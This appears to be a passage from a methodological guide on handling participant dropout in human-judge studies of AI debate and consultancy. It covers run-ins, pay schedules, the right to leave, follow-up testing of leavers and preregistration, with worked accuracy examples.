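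The Central Bank trial had something close to a run-in. All participants completed a first task without AI, and only then did the researchers randomly assign them. About 208 staff registered, 175 finished at least the first task, and the published trial covers 143. So about half of the loss seems to have come before assignment. (The researchers' own figure of 25% lies between the 31% lost since registration and the 18% lost since the first task.)

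The first task also gave the researchers a baseline score, but the score on the data questions was not much use because 49 of 67 people got full marks. A trial session for judges should be hard enough to separate strong judges from weak ones, so that the researchers can check later whether one group was more likely to leave.

A study with a run-in measures the effect only for the people who complete it. Suppose that of the 100 judges in the main example, 5 strong and 25 weak ones leave during the run-in. The remaining 70 average 73% accuracy. If debate would raise weak judges' accuracy by 10 points and strong judges' by 2, the average gain is 6 points for all 100 but only about 5 for the 70. The comparison between the arms is fair, but it underestimates how much debate would help the people who signed up. Dismissing weak judges after the trial session, as Parrish and colleagues did after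 their pilot, narrows the group further.

A run-in also means that some of the learning a study may want to measure happens before the study begins, because judges probably improve most in their first sessions. It cannot prevent dropout that a protocol causes later. Researchers could let everyone try both debate and consultancy in the run-in, so that people who hate either one leave before assignment, but then every judge would start with some practice in the other arm's protocol.

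Fitzpatrick and colleagues tried to prevent dropout in another way, by letting staff choose between the document questions and the data questions. People with technical jobs tended to choose the data questions. On those, the control group scored 36.5 out of 40 without AI, which left little room for the tool to help. The researchers suspect that this partly explains why the AI group did worse, and they would assign the tasks at random in a future trial.

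### Flat pay, bonuses and rising payments

The table below compares pay schedules that each cost 210 dollars on average for a judge who completes six one-hour sessions of 20 questions. The dollar amounts are invented. As in the main example, strong judges are right 80% of the time and weak judges 60%.

| Schedule | Pay | Earned by the end of session 2 | Still to earn by finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
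| Flat | $35 a session | $70 | $140 |
| Completion bonus | $30 a session, $30 for finishing | $60 | $150 |
| Rising | $25, then $4 more each session | $54 | $156 |
| Accuracy bonus, strong judge | $27 a session, plus $1 per right answer and minus $1 per wrong one | $78 | $156 |
| Accuracy bonus, weak judge | The same | $62 | $124 |

The accuracy bonus is the only schedule that gives weak judges less reason to stay than strong ones.

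The evidence for **rising payments** comes mainly from Auer and colleagues. They offered workers 50 cents, one dollar or two dollars for a half-hour survey, then the same amount, twice as much or four times as much for a second one. The table shows the share who returned, with the second payment in brackets.

| First payment | Same again | Double | Four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 18% ($0.50) | 25% ($1) | 50% ($2) |
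| $1 | 35% ($1) | 38% ($2) | 55% ($4) |
| $2 | 45% ($2) | 43% ($4) | 70% ($8) |

Retention seems to depend more on the second payment than on the first. Among people offered two dollars for the second survey, between 38% and 50% returned, whatever they had earned for the first. Each group had only about 40 people, so small differences mean little. The researchers posted the nine offers one after another, and workers chose whether to accept, so better offers may have attracted different people. Chandler, in *Using Mechanical Turk to Collect Longitudinal Data*, also advises paying more for the second session than the first, and notes that the benefit of higher pay shrinks above six dollars an hour.

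The evidence on **higher flat pay** is mixed. Ritchey and colleagues randomly assigned people to an advertised 7.25 or 14.50 dollars an hour for a half-hour study, and 40% dropped out at the lower rate compared with 23% at the higher one. But in *Intervals, Incentives, and Individual Habits*, raising pay from £6 to £9 an hour had no significant effect on retention. Most of Ritchey and colleagues' dropouts quit partway through a dull task, so higher pay may do more to help people finish a session than to bring them back weeks later. Doubling the rate is also a bigger change than raising it by half. In a study that already pays well, such as Khan and colleagues' at 35 dollars an hour, a few dollars more would probably have little effect. METR's experience suggests that large pay cuts have more.

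A **completion bonus** on top of the £9 rate made no significant difference in the same experiment. Jones still recommends one, but expects only larger bonuses to matter.

*Evaluating the Effect of Monetary Incentives on Web Survey Response Rates* notes that paying people before they answer a survey generally works better than paying them afterwards, but that some studies with repeated surveys found the opposite.

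None of these experiments compared accuracy bonuses with flat pay. In *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024) paid 400 people mostly by their score in a bidding game and lost only 23 of them, but the game was a single online session and had no flat-pay version. These studies therefore cannot show whether accuracy bonuses or public rankings drive out weak judges.

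Accuracy bonuses give judges a reason to try, but they can make the bias worse even as they raise retention. Suppose an accuracy bonus keeps all 50 strong judges in the main example but doesn't change how many weak ones stay. Session 6 then has 65 judges instead of 60, and they average 75.4%. A completion bonus that halved the losses in both groups would keep 80 judges, who would average about 72%. Researchers who want to reward accuracy can keep the bonus small and reveal it only after the last session, so that no judge learns midway that they are doing badly.

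Choosing experienced participants also raises retention. In *Intervals, Incentives, and Individual Habits*, experience on the platform predicted retention better than any other personal characteristic. Jones reports that participants' odds of completing all sessions were 23% higher for every 1,000 tasks they had previously had approved, but warns that experienced participants are less naive. In an oversight study, such judges could already have rated a lot of AI-written text.

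If one arm is more demanding, equal pay may not give its judges an equal reason to stay. At 12 dollars per transcript, a judge who needs 30 minutes for a debate earns 24 dollars an hour, while one who needs 20 minutes for a consultancy earns 36. Paying by the hour removes this difference, but an hour of debates may still be more tiring than an hour of consultancies.

Researchers can make sessions equally long and raise the completion bonus in both arms until the harder one keeps enough judges. This is simpler than paying more only in the harder arm, because pay might affect how carefully judges work, which would make it hard to separate the effect of pay from that of the protocol. Auer and colleagues found that pay had no substantial influence on performance, while Ritchey and colleagues found a weak link between higher pay and accuracy.

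### The right to leave

Ethics boards generally expect studies to let people leave at any time and keep what they have earned. Auer and colleagues told workers that skipping the second survey would not affect their pay for the first.

Other studies put more pressure on people to stay. Ritchey and colleagues told participants in capital letters that they would not be paid until they completed both parts. Eight people finished only the first part and, under that rule, earned nothing. Half of the participants also had to type a promise to complete the whole task, but the promise had no significant effect on dropout. The exercise study did not pay for incomplete weeks, so someone who stopped on day 13 lost six days' pay.

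Prolific's rules now limit how long researchers can withhold pay. According to Jones, the site pays participants automatically 21 days after they complete a session, and researchers must approve each session before a participant can start the next.

Pressure to stay can also spoil the data. Suppose the 40 judges who left in the main example instead stay only for the money and guess, so they are right half the time. All 100 judges then complete session 6, and they average 65%. That is 5 points below the true 70%, an error as large as when the 40 left and the remaining judges averaged 75%.

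A completion bonus is easier to defend if it is a small part of total pay, such as the $30 out of $210 in the table of schedules. Reminders also need a limit. Ritchey and colleagues sent one every 36 hours for up to three weeks, or as many as 14 in total. Judges who are students or employees of the researchers may find it hard to refuse a request, so someone with no authority over them should send the reminders.

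Researchers should also ask judges at the start for permission to contact them once more if they stop attending. A judge who agrees can stop attending sessions but stay in the study, which makes the follow-up below possible. Suh and colleagues invited only people who had already agreed to further contact.

### Testing a sample of the judges who left

Researchers can test the judges who left instead of guessing how accurate they are. A random sample is enough, provided that nearly everyone in it takes the test.

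In the main example, the researchers pick 10 of the 40 leavers at random and pay them well for a single test, with the same protocol and the same kind of questions as session 6. In expectation the ten average 62.5%, and the accuracy of the whole group is:

0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 62.5% = 70%

If ten leavers answer 20 questions each, their average has a standard error of about four points. Leavers make up 40% of the group, so the standard error of the combined figure is only about two points.

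The same method corrects a comparison between arms. In the example where debate appeared 10 points better because it had kept mostly strong judges, the judges who left the consultancy arm average 77.5%. The consultancy arm's accuracy is then 0.6 × 65% + 0.4 × 77.5%, or 70%, the same as the debate arm's.

Researchers learn more by persistently following up with a random sample of leavers than by sending all of them an email. If 40 of 100 judges leave and 12 reply to the email, the researchers still have no follow-up data on 28, so the worst-case range for average accuracy is 28 points wide. The 12 are probably also the most motivated of the leavers. If the researchers instead sample ten leavers and persuade nine to respond, each sampled judge represents four leavers, so the one who doesn't respond leaves a range only four points wide, plus sampling error.

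The test measures how accurate the judges who dropped out are now, without the practice they missed. That is the right figure for a treatment policy estimand, but it may be too low for a hypothetical estimand of how accurate they would be if they had stayed.

Paying people who quit to take the test can also give some judges a reason to quit, if they know in advance that they may receive 40 dollars for half an hour's work. Offering the same test for the same pay to a few randomly chosen judges who stayed would remove most of that incentive.

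### What to fix in advance

Nearly every choice in this section can shift a result by several points, so researchers should decide before seeing any accuracy figures. A preregistration is a dated public plan that records these choices. The table shows what a preregistration might contain for a six-session comparison of debate and consultancy.

| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Main quantity | Accuracy in session 6 of everyone assigned |
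| Time of assignment | After one trial session and before session 1 |
| Recruits | 64 assigned to each arm, to finish with at least 40 if 93% return each time |
| Replacements | One extra batch if either arm has fewer than 50 judges after session 3, assigned at random across both arms |
| Late starts and absences | Judges may start up to a week late and may return after missing a session; missed answers count as missing |
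| Removals | Only for failing checks that everyone takes before assignment |
| Pay and reminders | The same hourly rate, completion bonus and limit of two reminders in both arms |
| Follow-up | A random quarter of the leavers in each arm, with 20 questions for a flat fee |
| Missing results | Combine stayers with the follow-up sample; as checks, weight by trial score and calculate Lee bounds |
| Reporting | Numbers assigned, present, removed and analysed, for each arm and session |

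The threshold of 50 judges comes from the formula at the start of the section. If 93% of the remaining judges return for each of three more sessions, about 40 of the 50 will be left.

Elokda and colleagues had not preregistered any exclusions, so they kept all 23 dropouts in the analysis. Excluding them would have made the results slightly more favourable, but it would not have removed their influence on the other participants, because participants bid against each other and the software entered a bid of zero for anyone who had dropped out. Oversight studies with human debaters have a similar problem, since a debater who quits also affects the judges.

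They had to replace some of their other planned analyses, and an appendix lists which ones they kept and why they changed the rest. Researchers who change a dropout rule partway through a study can do the same, and should also report whether they had already seen each arm's accuracy when they changed it.
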